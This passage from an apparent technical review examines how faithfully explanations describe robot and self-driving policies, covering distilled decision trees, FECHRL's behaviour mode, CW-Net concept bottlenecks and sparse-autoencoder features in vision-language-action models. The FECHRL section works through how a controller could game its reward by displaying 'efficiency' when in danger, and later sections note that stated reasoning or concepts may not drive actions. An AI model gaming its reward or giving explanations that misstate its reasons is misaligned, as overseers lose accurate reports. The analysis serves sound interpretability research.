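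The choice of facts matters just as much. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, built such a graph from 830 recorded drives. They included unsafe desires, such as ignoring pedestrians, to look for dangerous habits. Their data didn't include the colour of traffic lights, so they assumed every light was red. A car that correctly drove through a green light would therefore seem to lack the intention to stop.

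### When 98 per cent agreement is not enough

Suppose engineers test a copy of the navigation robot's policy on 10,000 recorded states. In 250 of them, the robot will hit something unless it turns.

| Recorded states | Number | Copy agrees with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 9,750 | 100% |
| Just before a possible collision | 250 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 98% |

Parents who use this copy to predict what the robot will do when a toddler steps in front of it would be wrong four times out of five. The 98 per cent fidelity figure is correct, but it mostly reflects how well the copy matches the network when the robot is crossing empty floor.

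Bastani and colleagues prove that how often a copy agrees with the best policy can be a very poor measure of how well it performs. In a 300-step version of their example, one copy differs from the best policy in a single step and earns nothing, because that step was the turn towards the reward. Another copy differs in all steps but one and earns more than 299 of the 300 available points by reaching a different reward.

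Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give a similar warning about graphs. In their example, an agent should move up only when a traffic light is green, which is rare. A graph that confuses green with yellow scores better on average at predicting the agent's actions than one that recognises green, although only the second can represent the right behaviour.

VIPER's weights help with this. If the 250 dangerous states each have a weight of 3.69 and the others 0.1, the dangerous states make up 49 per cent of the examples used for fitting, instead of 2.5 per cent. Fidelity calculated with the same weights would be 61 per cent instead of 98.

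Weights can't help with states that nobody recorded. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) adds invented states in which robots are close to obstacles, walls or each other and moving towards them, and labels each one with the teacher's action. Its student is another neural network, but engineers could fit a tree in the same way. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) records only states in which at least one power line is above 85 per cent of its limit. A tree fitted this way can use its 100 leaves for emergencies, but nobody should rely on it for ordinary operation.

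Separate fidelity figures for ordinary and dangerous states would serve users best. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to sort the states by defining one as critical if some actions are too risky and others aren't. A wrong copy would mislead people most in these critical states.

### The same choices for different reasons

Even if the copy always agreed with the network, the two might respond to different things. If every chair in the recorded rooms stood next to a wall, one tree could turn left because of the chair and another because of the wall. Both trees would have a fidelity of 100 per cent, but at most one could match what the network responds to. They would act differently only when someone put a chair in the middle of the room.

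A tree's structure partly reflects how engineers built it. Gjærum and colleagues set the improved docking trees to test position first, so the tests at the top of those trees are not evidence that the network prioritizes position.

A copy can also have faults that the original network lacks. Bastani and colleagues made a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A mathematical check then found a starting position from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position, so anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to it.

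In situations like those in which the engineers tested the copy, most users arguably don't need the network's reasons. Someone who wants to know whether the robot will enter the kitchen only needs a copy that predicts this correctly, just as one can predict a bus from its timetable without knowing how the company drew it up. This argument is much weaker once someone rearranges the furniture, because the accuracy of the copy's predictions then depends on whether it responds to the same things as the network.

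The problem disappears if the tree controls the robot in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended, but then the tree has to be good enough at the robot's task.

### Refitting after new learning

When the robot learns something new, the copy still describes the old policy. Computing the new policy's action in a given state takes only one run of the network, but finding the right states to test takes more work. For Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of 10 games each. A household robot could hardly do the same at home, because in every round an imperfect tree would have to steer it around the furniture. The manufacturer would need to simulate the home or rely on recorded and invented states.

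*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticises a related practice, in which the tree itself learns the policy and engineers rebuild it from scratch as the policy improves. This is inefficient for realistic tasks and is not guaranteed to reach a solution.

A new tree may also look different even when the policy has hardly changed. Gjærum and colleagues found that their first method was very sensitive to the data, and they add some randomness when choosing the questions. An owner who compared last week's tree with today's could mistake the difference for a change in the robot. Fitting several trees to the same policy would show how much they vary when the robot has learned nothing new.

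Engineers could save some work by keeping the old tree and refitting it only when its outputs start to differ from the network's. Gjærum and colleagues suggest using a similar comparison as an alarm for network failure, because the first docking tree and the network differed most in runs where the network failed. With a robot that keeps learning, the alarm would also go off when the network had improved and the tree was out of date.

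## Building readable steps into the robot's controller

A decision tree copied from a network can match the network's choices and still give the wrong reasons for them. Engineers can avoid this problem by having the robot compute something readable and use it to choose each action. Qin and Zhao built such a step into their lidar robot, which learned four environments in turn. Their method, FECHRL, computes a *behaviour mode*, two numbers that stand for safety and efficiency, and uses them to choose the action. A user could then hear that the robot slowed down because its mode had shifted towards safety.

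### From 90 distances to two numbers

At each step the robot receives 90 lidar distances. One part of the network compresses them into a shorter list of features, z. A small layer computes the mode, m, from the features, and the last part computes the action, a:

$$z = f(\text{lidar}), \qquad m = g(z), \qquad a = \pi(z, m, b, u)$$

Here b holds two numbers describing the goal, and u is a two-number velocity command, presumably the previous command. In the published readings, the two mode numbers add up to 1, for example 0.46 for safety and 0.54 for efficiency, so the mode is in effect a single position on a scale between safety and efficiency.

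A number inside a network doesn't mean "safety" just because someone labels it that way. Qin and Zhao try to give it this meaning through the reward. A fixed set of fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules that can apply partly, turns the mode into five weights. Each weight scales one part of the reward:

| Weight | What it scales |
|---|---|
| Speed | Penalty for driving faster or slower than 0.2 m/s |
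| Turning | Penalty for turning quickly |
| Progress | Bonus for being closer to the goal than at the start |
| Heading | Penalty for facing away from the goal |
| Obstacle | Penalty of 20 points for being within 0.22 m of an obstacle |

The robot also receives a task reward that doesn't depend on the mode: 2,500 points for reaching the goal, −2,000 for a collision or for running out of time, and bonuses for a short path and a quick arrival. When the mode shifts towards safety, the rules raise the obstacle weight, so the robot loses more points for coming close to an obstacle. Training should then make it more careful in such situations.

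Under this arrangement, the robot could reduce its penalty by changing its mode rather than its driving. Suppose it spends ten steps within 0.22 metres of an obstacle. With an obstacle weight of 0.73, it loses 146 points. If the mode shifted so that the weight fell to 0.10, it would lose 20 points for the same driving. Training that adjusted the mode to maximise the weighted reward could therefore produce a robot that displays "efficiency" whenever it is in danger.

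Qin and Zhao split training into two alternating loops to prevent this. The inner loop keeps the mode layer fixed and trains the rest of the controller on the weighted reward. The outer loop adjusts only the mode layer, using a second critic that learns from the task reward alone. Shrinking a penalty has no benefit in the outer loop because that critic's reward excludes the five weighted terms.

The separation is incomplete, though, because the inner loop still trains the part of the network that produces the features. The mode depends on those features, so the weighted reward can change it indirectly. Qin and Zhao don't report a run with a single loop, so it is unclear how often the cheating would occur or how much of it the second loop prevents.

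### Strong imitation, then weak

Random exploration in a crowded room mostly produces collisions. Qin and Zhao therefore have the robot imitate demonstrated actions at the start of each new environment. Training reduces a total loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_{BC} + L_{reg}$$

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_BC is the average squared difference between the robot's action and the demonstrated one, and L_reg contains the replay and weight protection that limit forgetting. λ is 10 for the first 20 per cent of attempts and 0.01 after that. (One equation in the paper implies a starting value of 1.) If the robot's turning speed differs from the demonstrated one by 0.2, this adds 0.4 to the loss in the first stage and 0.0004 in the second. The later environments take 1,000 attempts each, which leaves the robot 800 in each to find its own way of driving.

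The drop in λ can upset the critic. During imitation, the critic learns mostly from good driving, and a neural network may then assign high values to actions that the robot has never tried. Once imitation no longer holds the robot back, it follows those values into obstacles. Qin and Zhao replace the neural critic with 600 fuzzy rules:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{600} \bar{w}_k\, y_k$$

Each rule covers a region of states and actions. The number y_k is the rule's value, and w̄_k is the degree to which the rule applies, scaled so that all the degrees add up to 1. If two rules have values of 8 and −5 and apply to degrees of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−5) = 5.4. An update changes each rule's value in proportion to the rule's degree, so experience in one situation hardly affects rules for very different ones. The values start small, so estimates for untried actions stay low while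 the nearest rules have had little training.

In the first environment, the switch came at attempt 60. With a neural critic, the success rate began to fall about 40 attempts later and eventually collapsed, while with the fuzzy critic it kept rising. The fuzzy critic makes training steadier but does little to help a user understand a decision, because it only scores actions during training and few people would read its 600 rules.

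### Four environments in sequence

Qin and Zhao trained each version five times from different random starts. After the last environment, the average success rates in all four were:

| Method | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FECHRL | 100% | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| FECHRL, imitation fading exponentially | 100% | 83% | 93% | 89% |
| FECHRL, imitation fading along an S-curve | 100% | 88% | 80% | 83% |
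| Plain learner | 75% | 43% | 42% | 80% |

The plain learner is labelled KGDDPG in the results, which matches the name of an earlier method by Qin and Zhao that uses prior knowledge to guide learning. The plain learner therefore probably had some guidance.

Some of FECHRL's advantage appeared before the robot had trained in a given environment. After training in the second environment, FECHRL succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts at the third, compared with 46 per cent for the plain learner. After training in the third, its success rate was 82 per cent. Earlier training prepared it less well for the fourth, where its success rate was 22 per cent before training there and 89 per cent afterwards.

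Qin and Zhao don't report a version without the behaviour mode, so the results don't show whether it helps the robot keep its skills.

### Do the readings make sense?

Qin and Zhao used a fifth environment, a narrow corridor, to test the explanations. They expected efficiency to dominate there, because a robot in a corridor should avoid needless turns and keep moving. Without imitation, the robot failed to learn the task. With strong imitation throughout, it learned to get through the corridor, but its mode stayed on safety, with a high obstacle weight and a low turning weight. With the two-stage schedule, it succeeded about as often, and its mode gradually moved towards efficiency. Qin and Zhao conclude that a robot needs freedom to explore for its mode to fit its surroundings.

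The comparison shows that the training schedule affects the mode, and that two robots can succeed about equally often in the same corridor while one displays "safety" and the other "efficiency". The mode might have changed how they drove, such as their speed or their distance from the walls, but Qin and Zhao compare only success rates, weights and modes. If the full-imitation robot did drive more cautiously, "safety" would describe it faithfully, even if caution is unsuitable in a corridor.

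The other evidence from simulation is four moments of one drive in the fourth environment:

| Step | Situation | Mode | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standing still, far from the goal | Safety 0.46, efficiency 0.54 | All at similar levels |
| 22 | Facing the goal, obstacles near | Shifts to safety | Turning falls from 0.68 to 0.35, obstacle rises to 0.73 |
| 61 | Close to the goal, wrong heading, no obstacles near | Shifts to efficiency | Speed and heading rise to about 0.39 |
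| 73 | About to arrive, obstacles near | Safety 0.76, efficiency 0.24 | Not stated |

Qin and Zhao also drove a physical robot to five targets in each of two rooms. They show the mode on the way to one target in each room. The safety number stayed low in the open room but rose as the robot approached obstacles in the cluttered room, which differed from the training environments.

All these readings match what a person would expect, which makes the explanations plausible, but the expectations are flexible. Qin and Zhao count safety as the right mode near obstacles in a room, and efficiency as the right mode between the close walls of a corridor. Both judgements are reasonable, but one could defend the opposite choice in either place. A stronger test would be to state the expected mode for several hundred situations in advance and then count the matches. Qin and Zhao also don't report a user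 study, so we don't know whether seeing the robot's mode helps people predict what it will do.

### A mode the controller could ignore

Even a perfect match with human expectations wouldn't show that the mode affects the action, because the final part of the controller also receives the features z directly. One sentence describing the network omits this direct path, but the equation for the action and the published algorithm both include it. The controller can therefore use the features to detect a nearby obstacle and turn away, whatever the mode is.

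The reward doesn't rule this out. It penalises closeness to obstacles more heavily when the safety number is high, but the robot can learn the resulting caution from the features, since they also determine the safety number. The outer training loop doesn't force the controller to use the mode either. It adjusts the mode layer's weights ψ with the gradient

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \psi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Q_\xi}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \psi}\right]$$

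Q_ξ is the critic trained on the task reward, and ∂a/∂m is how much the action changes when the mode changes. If the action doesn't depend on the mode, ∂a/∂m is zero and the mode layer stops learning. The formula doesn't push ∂a/∂m away from zero. The gradual shift in the corridor suggests that the mode had some influence on the action, but changes in the features could also have caused it.

The five reward weights and the accompanying chart of active rules play no part in choosing the action. The robot computes the action from the features, the mode, the goal and the velocity command, so a robot that has finished learning would drive the same way if someone deleted the fuzzy reward rules. Fixed rules calculate the weights from the mode, so displaying the weights and active rules adds no information beyond the mode. For a robot that has finished learning, an explanation such as "it turned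 because the turning penalty fell" would be unfaithful. While the robot is still learning, an engineer can see from the weights which penalties are shaping the next update.

An intervention test would show whether the controller uses the mode. In such a test, one changes by hand the thing an explanation names and watches the action. For example, one could take a recorded moment with an obstacle ahead and replace the mode (0.24, 0.76) with (0.76, 0.24), leaving the features, goal and velocity command unchanged. If the speed drops from, say, 0.18 to 0.10 metres per second, the mode matters at that moment and works in the direction its name implies. It doesn't matter there if the action stays the same. Repeating the test for thousands of recorded moments would take only one extra run of a small network for each.

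Some combinations, such as an obstacle directly ahead with an efficiency of 0.95, would be unlike anything in training, and the robot's response to them might be uninformative. The tester should therefore use mode values that occurred with similar features during training. Driving whole routes with the mode held at one value would then show whether "safety" keeps the robot further from obstacles.

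A robot that keeps learning would need this test again after each task, because the same displayed safety value of 0.76 might slow it markedly after the second environment and hardly at all after the fourth. Qin and Zhao do not report this test or any other check that the mode keeps its meaning from task to task.

### Forcing decisions through named concepts

Removing the direct path would leave the controller with only the mode, the goal and the velocity command. The robot then couldn't steer round the chair, because a single position between safety and efficiency doesn't indicate whether the chair is on the left or the right. A readable step would need more than two numbers to include all the information the controller needs for its decision.

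A *concept bottleneck* is a design of this kind that makes a deep-learning model base its predictions on a set of concepts people understand (MIT, *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, 2026). Human experts usually choose the concepts in advance. For a self-driving car, these might include "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle".

Researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional put such a bottleneck, CW-Net, into a real car, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design in detail. Motional's experimental planner had learned from 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. For each decision, the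 planner considers 146 possible paths, scores how closely each resembles human driving, and picks the one with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces the planner's last layer with two new ones:

$$r'_i = R'(C(z_i))$$

Here z_i is the network's internal description of the scene together with path i. The layer C turns it into a score for each concept, and R′ turns those scores into the reward for that path. R′ has no direct access to z_i, unlike the last part of Qin and Zhao's controller. The rest of the planner stays fixed while the new layers learn to match human labels for the concepts and, at the same time, to pick the same path as the original planner.

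The bottleneck had very little effect on driving performance. CW-Net's ranking of the paths agreed with the original planner's choice in 94 to 95 per cent of cases. In simulation, the planner avoided at-fault collisions in 90.9 per cent of lane-following scenes both with and without the bottleneck. In scenes that began from a standstill, it avoided them in 80.7 per cent with the bottleneck and 80.3 per cent without it.

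The concepts themselves were much less accurate. Across two sets of training data, one with 8 concepts and one with 10, accuracy on unseen examples averaged 54 per cent. Average precision (the share of detections that were right) was 23 per cent, and average recall (the share of real cases detected) was 77 per cent.

| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | 73% | 93% |
| Approaching a stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% |
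| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% |
| Close to a pedestrian | 3% | 84% |
| Close to a cyclist | 0% | 42% |

The version in *Nature* used more data. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports 130 million training examples and describes the concepts as accurate in a wide range of settings. The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published supplementary results still show errors in recognising concepts.

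Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors can be informative, and one road test supports this. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, while the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1 per cent. The safety driver noticed the mismatch and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one, but a separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

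In another test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, where there was none. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again in the same place, which refutes the driver's explanation. The test supports the display's explanation less directly, because Kenny and colleagues don't report lowering the "stopped vehicle" score by hand to see whether the car would drive on.

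In a third case, the car stopped near parked vehicles. For this case, Kenny and colleagues used a variant that keeps the original planner in control and calculates the concepts alongside it, so the result doesn't test the bottleneck. They acknowledge that this variant may be less faithful.

Tomov (2026) writes in Motional's account of the work, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test from the same study is a counterexample. The bottleneck covers the planner's decisions, which other systems in the car can override.

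### More information than the name covers

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the final decision depends only on the concept scores. The layers do connect this way, but a score could still contain information that its name doesn't describe.

Suppose the navigation robot has a bottleneck with a single concept, "obstacle near", scored from 0 to 1. During training, the network could settle on scores of 0.70 to 0.79 for obstacles on the left and 0.80 to 0.89 for obstacles on the right. The controller would then steer round both correctly. The user would see an accurate label, "obstacle near", each time, but would not know that the first decimal digit decides the direction. This problem is called *leakage*, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) examine it in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*.

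CW-Net appears to leak, judging by its own figures. Its pedestrian detections were wrong 97 times out of 100, yet the car drove almost exactly as it did with the original planner. That would be very unlikely if the final layer treated the pedestrian score as a sign of real pedestrians. In addition, several concepts, such as being at an intersection, describe the scene, which is the same for all 146 paths. To rank the paths as the original planner did, the final layer probably relies on small differences in the scores that no driver would notice on a display.

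The 2024 paper doesn't mention leakage or include a measure against it. One remedy would be to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. But eight such answers allow at most 256 combinations, and paths with the same answers would tie, so the car would probably drive worse.

A later study, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the named concepts contribute to the output. The study, which shares a senior author with CW-Net, trained CW-Net's architecture on a simulated racing car and a simulated aircraft that follows another. The researchers mixed concept scores from moments with different labels, fed the mixtures to the final layer and measured how far each concept's score moved the output.

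| System | Concept accuracy | Share of the effect from concepts that were present |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, CW-Net | 90% | 33% |
| Racing car, new design | 93% | 90% |
| Aircraft, CW-Net | 91% and 98% | 50% |
| Aircraft, new design | 96% and 99% | 95% |

The racing car has three concepts (left, right and straight), exactly one of which is present at a time. The aircraft has four, two of which are present at a time. CW-Net's shares of 33 and 50 per cent are therefore what an even spread of the effect over all the concepts, present or absent, would give. A standard concept bottleneck for recognising bird species had a similar result. It identified 97.7 per cent of visual attributes correctly, but the attributes that were present accounted for only 41.6 per cent of the effect.

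An absent concept can have a legitimate effect on driving. A car may reasonably drive faster because there is no cyclist, and a low score for "left" gives the final layer information about the bend ahead. But a user who hears only about the concepts that are present would miss two thirds of what moved the racing car's controls. The experiment used retrained copies in simulators, so its percentages don't apply directly to Motional's car.

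The new design represents each concept as a list of numbers that shrinks towards zero when the concept is absent, so an absent concept has almost nothing to contribute. Training also penalises the network if an absent concept affects the output, if the present concepts don't add up to the expert's action, or if the concepts' separate effects don't add up to the total. An optional penalty applies if a present concept contributes too little. Most of the improvement came from the structure, because the shares were already 88 per cent for both the racing car and the aircraft without the penalties.

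For the aircraft, the new design copied the expert's actions almost as closely as CW-Net. For the racing car, its squared error was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, though Rountree and colleagues watched both versions complete the task. The new design also doesn't prevent leakage. In the aircraft, each concept is a list of 16 numbers, which can hold a lot of information that the word "climb" doesn't convey. The researchers intend some of this, since they want the list to represent how a concept applies as well as whether it does.

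Mistakes in the training labels weakened the link between concepts and actions without showing up in the usual accuracy figure. When Rountree and colleagues made 10 per cent of the aircraft's training labels wrong, the share of the effect from present concepts fell from 97 to 72 per cent in that set of runs, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. A manufacturer that checked only whether its robot recognised chairs and stairs correctly would miss this change.

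## Reading the internal features of large robot models

CW-Net's engineers chose its concepts in advance and trained the car's planner to use them. Most vision-language-action models have no layer of predefined concepts, so researchers search the numbers inside the trained network for patterns a person could recognise, such as one that appears whenever the robot is about to grasp an object. Some models also write a few sentences of reasoning before each movement, which looks like a ready-made explanation.

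### From a language model to a robot policy

Like the Go2's network, a vision-language-action model is a policy that turns what the robot senses into an action, but it is far larger. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 3 billion weights, while the Go2's network has about 49,000.

Engineers build such a model by taking a network that has already learned to relate images to text and training it further to imitate recorded expert movements (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). OpenVLA, an open model, outputs movements much as a language model outputs words. Each movement consists of seven numbers, and the model picks one of 256 values for each. π0.5 produces movements with a separate, smaller network called the action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several rounds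 into a short sequence of movements.

A model trained only by imitation learns without a reward, so it has no Q-values to convert into percentages or split into parts. Increasingly, though, developers add reinforcement learning after imitation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for models that write out their reasoning. They first learn to imitate annotated demonstrations, then go through reinforcement learning with a reward for the task, such as keeping a car close to an expert's path. Neither stage labels what the network's internal numbers represent.

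### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

One unit in such a network may be active both when the gripper is above a cup and when a drawer is open. Networks seem to pack more concepts into a layer than it has units, which researchers call superposition, so each concept is spread over many units as a pattern, or *direction*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that tries to separate these patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the technique to language models and needed only recorded activity, without any labels. With a robot, it works like this:

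1. Run the robot and record the list of numbers, h, that one layer of the network passes on at each moment.
2. Train the autoencoder to turn h into a list of feature strengths, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and to rebuild h from that list.
3. Look at the moments when a feature is active and name it after what they have in common.
4. Strengthen or remove the feature while the robot works, and watch what it does.

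Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, write the training step as

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2 + \lambda L_{aux}$$

TopK keeps only the largest entries, on average 64 per recording, and sets the rest to zero. Without this limit, the autoencoder could copy its input. The loss L is the average squared rebuilding error over B recordings, plus a term that revives features that have stopped responding. The layer for OpenVLA has 32,768 features for the 4,096 numbers in each recording, while Jin and colleagues used only as many features as numbers for π0.5.

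To edit feature i, they multiply its strength by a factor α, which changes the network's numbers to

$$h' = h + (\alpha-1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

where d_i is the direction that the autoencoder has learned for the feature. If the feature has a strength of 4, a factor of 1.5 adds two more units of its direction and a factor of 0 removes all four. An inactive feature stays inactive, whatever the factor. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, instead add a fixed amount of the direction at every moment, including moments when the feature would normally be silent.

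### General features and memorised episodes

Swann and colleagues examined a random sample of 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and matched 95 of them to a recognisable event or visual state. One feature in π0.5 became active when the arm grasped or put down an object, so it activated twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another was active while the arm carried something and grew stronger as the arm neared the destination.

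These features are *general*, meaning they respond to the same kind of event in many episodes. A *memorised* feature responds to one episode or scene, often for most of its length. A robot that relies on memorised features may succeed in the kitchen where it was trained but fail once someone moves the table.

To sort thousands of features, Swann and colleagues labelled 30 by hand and fitted a formula to them. For models trained on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks, it is

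$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

Here o is how often the feature switches on in an episode where it is active, c is the share of episodes in which it is active, a is its typical peak strength and r is the share of the episode that each activation lasts. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a hypothetical feature that is active in 99 per cent of episodes, switching on three times in each for a tenth of the episode at a time, with a peak of 0.5, gets a probability of 97 per cent. One that is active in 1 per cent of episodes, switching on once and staying on for 80 per cent of the episode, gets 9 per cent.

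| Model and training data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (recordings from real robots) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, one part of LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The comparison between rows is more reliable than the percentages themselves. DROID contains 1,545 tasks and LIBERO 130, so it makes sense that training on DROID gave π0.5 a larger share of general features. But the formula puts every feature into one of two groups, even though nobody could interpret about a fifth of them, so the "memorised" group includes features that are just not clearly general.

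*Beyond Task Success* (2026) further divides general features into reactive features, which reflect what the robot is doing or seeing now, and predictive features, which carry evidence about later states or actions. Predictive features would be more useful to a user who wants to know what the robot will do next.

### Pushing a feature and watching the robot

If a feature is named correctly, strengthening it should change the robot's behaviour to match the name. One feature Swann and colleagues found is active when the gripper is above an object, just before a grasp. In all three tasks they tried, adding this feature continuously made the simulated arm move above the object and hover there without picking it up. Adding the "carrying" feature made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

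Häon and colleagues had earlier steered robots without an autoencoder. They labelled individual units with the words their output directions most resembled, then activated groups of units associated with "fast" or "slow". In ten simulated tasks, OpenVLA's arm moved on average 28 per cent further with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model related to π0.5 on 75 recordings of a physical arm carrying a toy penguin at various heights. The instructions never mentioned height, yet artificially activating "low" units produced the lowest paths and had a stronger effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. Activating "high" units made little difference. In a similar test of speed, activating "slow" units shortened the planned movements, but the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, so the test did not show whether steering would slow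 the arm itself.

Jin and colleagues looked for useful features automatically. Their software finds the moments when the arm changes course, groups similar ones into events such as grasping or releasing, and ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at those events. They then removed the top features one at a time in simulation:

| Part of the model | Success without edits | Event-related feature removed | Random active feature removed |
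|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

For OpenVLA, the ranking clearly identified features that matter. But removing a feature selected for one task harmed other tasks about as much, both in OpenVLA and in π0.5's action expert. Such features probably contribute to movement in general, so a label like "releases the bowl" would be too specific.

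### Why a successful push doesn't confirm the name

A push shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not that the robot normally uses that direction in the way its name implies. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues multiplied single features in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 and measured how high the arm lifted a bowl. One feature raised the lift by 7.2 centimetres and another by 6.1, with no failed attempts. The ranking had selected the first feature, but the second came from a random sample. Someone who saw only the second feature's result might call it the "lifting height" feature. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

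Researchers can also find directions with simple linear readouts. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, studies these readouts across several designs. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such readouts to tell π0.5's successful attempts from its failures, then pushed the network along the resulting directions. They used 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions and chose the strength of the push separately for each task. Average success rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent, while pushing along a random direction left it at 44.0. On a physical robot, success rose from 12 to 22 of 50 attempts at removing a memory module from a circuit board, and from 6 to 16 at unplugging a USB connector.

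In six of the 15 simulated tasks, and in both physical ones, Lei and colleagues pushed the network towards the side that the readout associated with failure. In three of those tasks, success rose by more than 50 percentage points. They chose which way to push by trial, and warn that a direction that predicts the outcome need not cause it. Their method makes the robot more reliable, but an explanation such as "I corrected a state that leads to failure" would have been wrong in these cases.

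A network can also hold information that has little effect on its actions. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared five vision-language-action models in more than 420,000 simulated attempts. A simple readout of each model's late layers could identify the type of instruction it had received with over 99 per cent accuracy. But when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. With no instruction, its success rate fell from 93 to 6 per cent in a scene that allowed ten different goals, but only from 91 to 32 per cent where the goal was easier to infer from the scene. A display could therefore show an active feature for "the user said no" while the robot continued the task.

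Removing a feature can also make it seem less important than it is. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature made no difference in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept and task combinations they tried, depending on the model. They attribute this to several features representing the same concept, so a robot may perform just as well without a feature it normally uses.

Their best-known experiment replaces much more than one feature. They recorded the activity of π0.5's action expert during one task, then copied it into the network while the robot was viewing a different scene and had a different instruction. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6 per cent of cases. For two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures were only 52 and 57 per cent, so a finding about one model's inner workings may not hold for another.

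Grant and colleagues repeated this with π0.5 on a physical arm, overwriting the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with the copied activity at every step. After they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still reached for its old position in all 50 trials. Without the copied activity, it went to the new position. They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why it often fails when objects move. However, overwriting such late layers at every step comes close to replaying the recorded commands. The late layers evidently contain the coordinates, but in normal operation the network can recompute them from the camera image.

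### The part the autoencoder leaves out

The features describe only what the autoencoder can rebuild. Jin and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters by replacing the network's original numbers with the rebuilt ones. In one middle layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation, yet the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA picks each number of a movement from 256 values, so a small error can make it pick the wrong value, and the errors add up until the arm typically stops moving. Even when they replaced the numbers in the last layer, the success rate was only 35 per cent. π0.5, whose movements are continuous, still succeeded in at least 95 per cent of attempts, whichever of the tested layers they replaced.

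A reconstruction score alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has kept the information a robot needs to act. Grant and colleagues found the same problem with π0.5 when their autoencoder averaged the model's activity over all positions in a planned sequence of movements. The autoencoder still accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in activity, but the model's success rate fell from 90 to 3 per cent because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it.

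When Jin and colleagues edit a feature, they add only the change to the model's original internal numbers. This preserves the information the autoencoder missed, so the robot works normally apart from the edit. The missed information still influences the robot but doesn't appear in any list of features.

### Written reasoning before acting

A few models write text that a person can read directly. DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, writes a short description of the scene and its next step before every ten movements. Told to turn on a stove, it writes, among other things, "The immediate goal is to rotate the knob." In the notation of Foutter and colleagues, slightly adapted, such a policy has two stages:

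$$\pi(a, c \mid o) = \pi(c \mid o)\;\pi(a \mid c, o)$$

The model first writes the text c from the observation o, then chooses the action a from o and c. The observation can therefore influence the action directly, as in Qin and Zhao's controller with its behaviour mode, and the usual training doesn't prevent this. According to *Do What You Say* (2025), the loss is a weighted sum of a text term and an action term, so a model can do well on both without relying on what it wrote.

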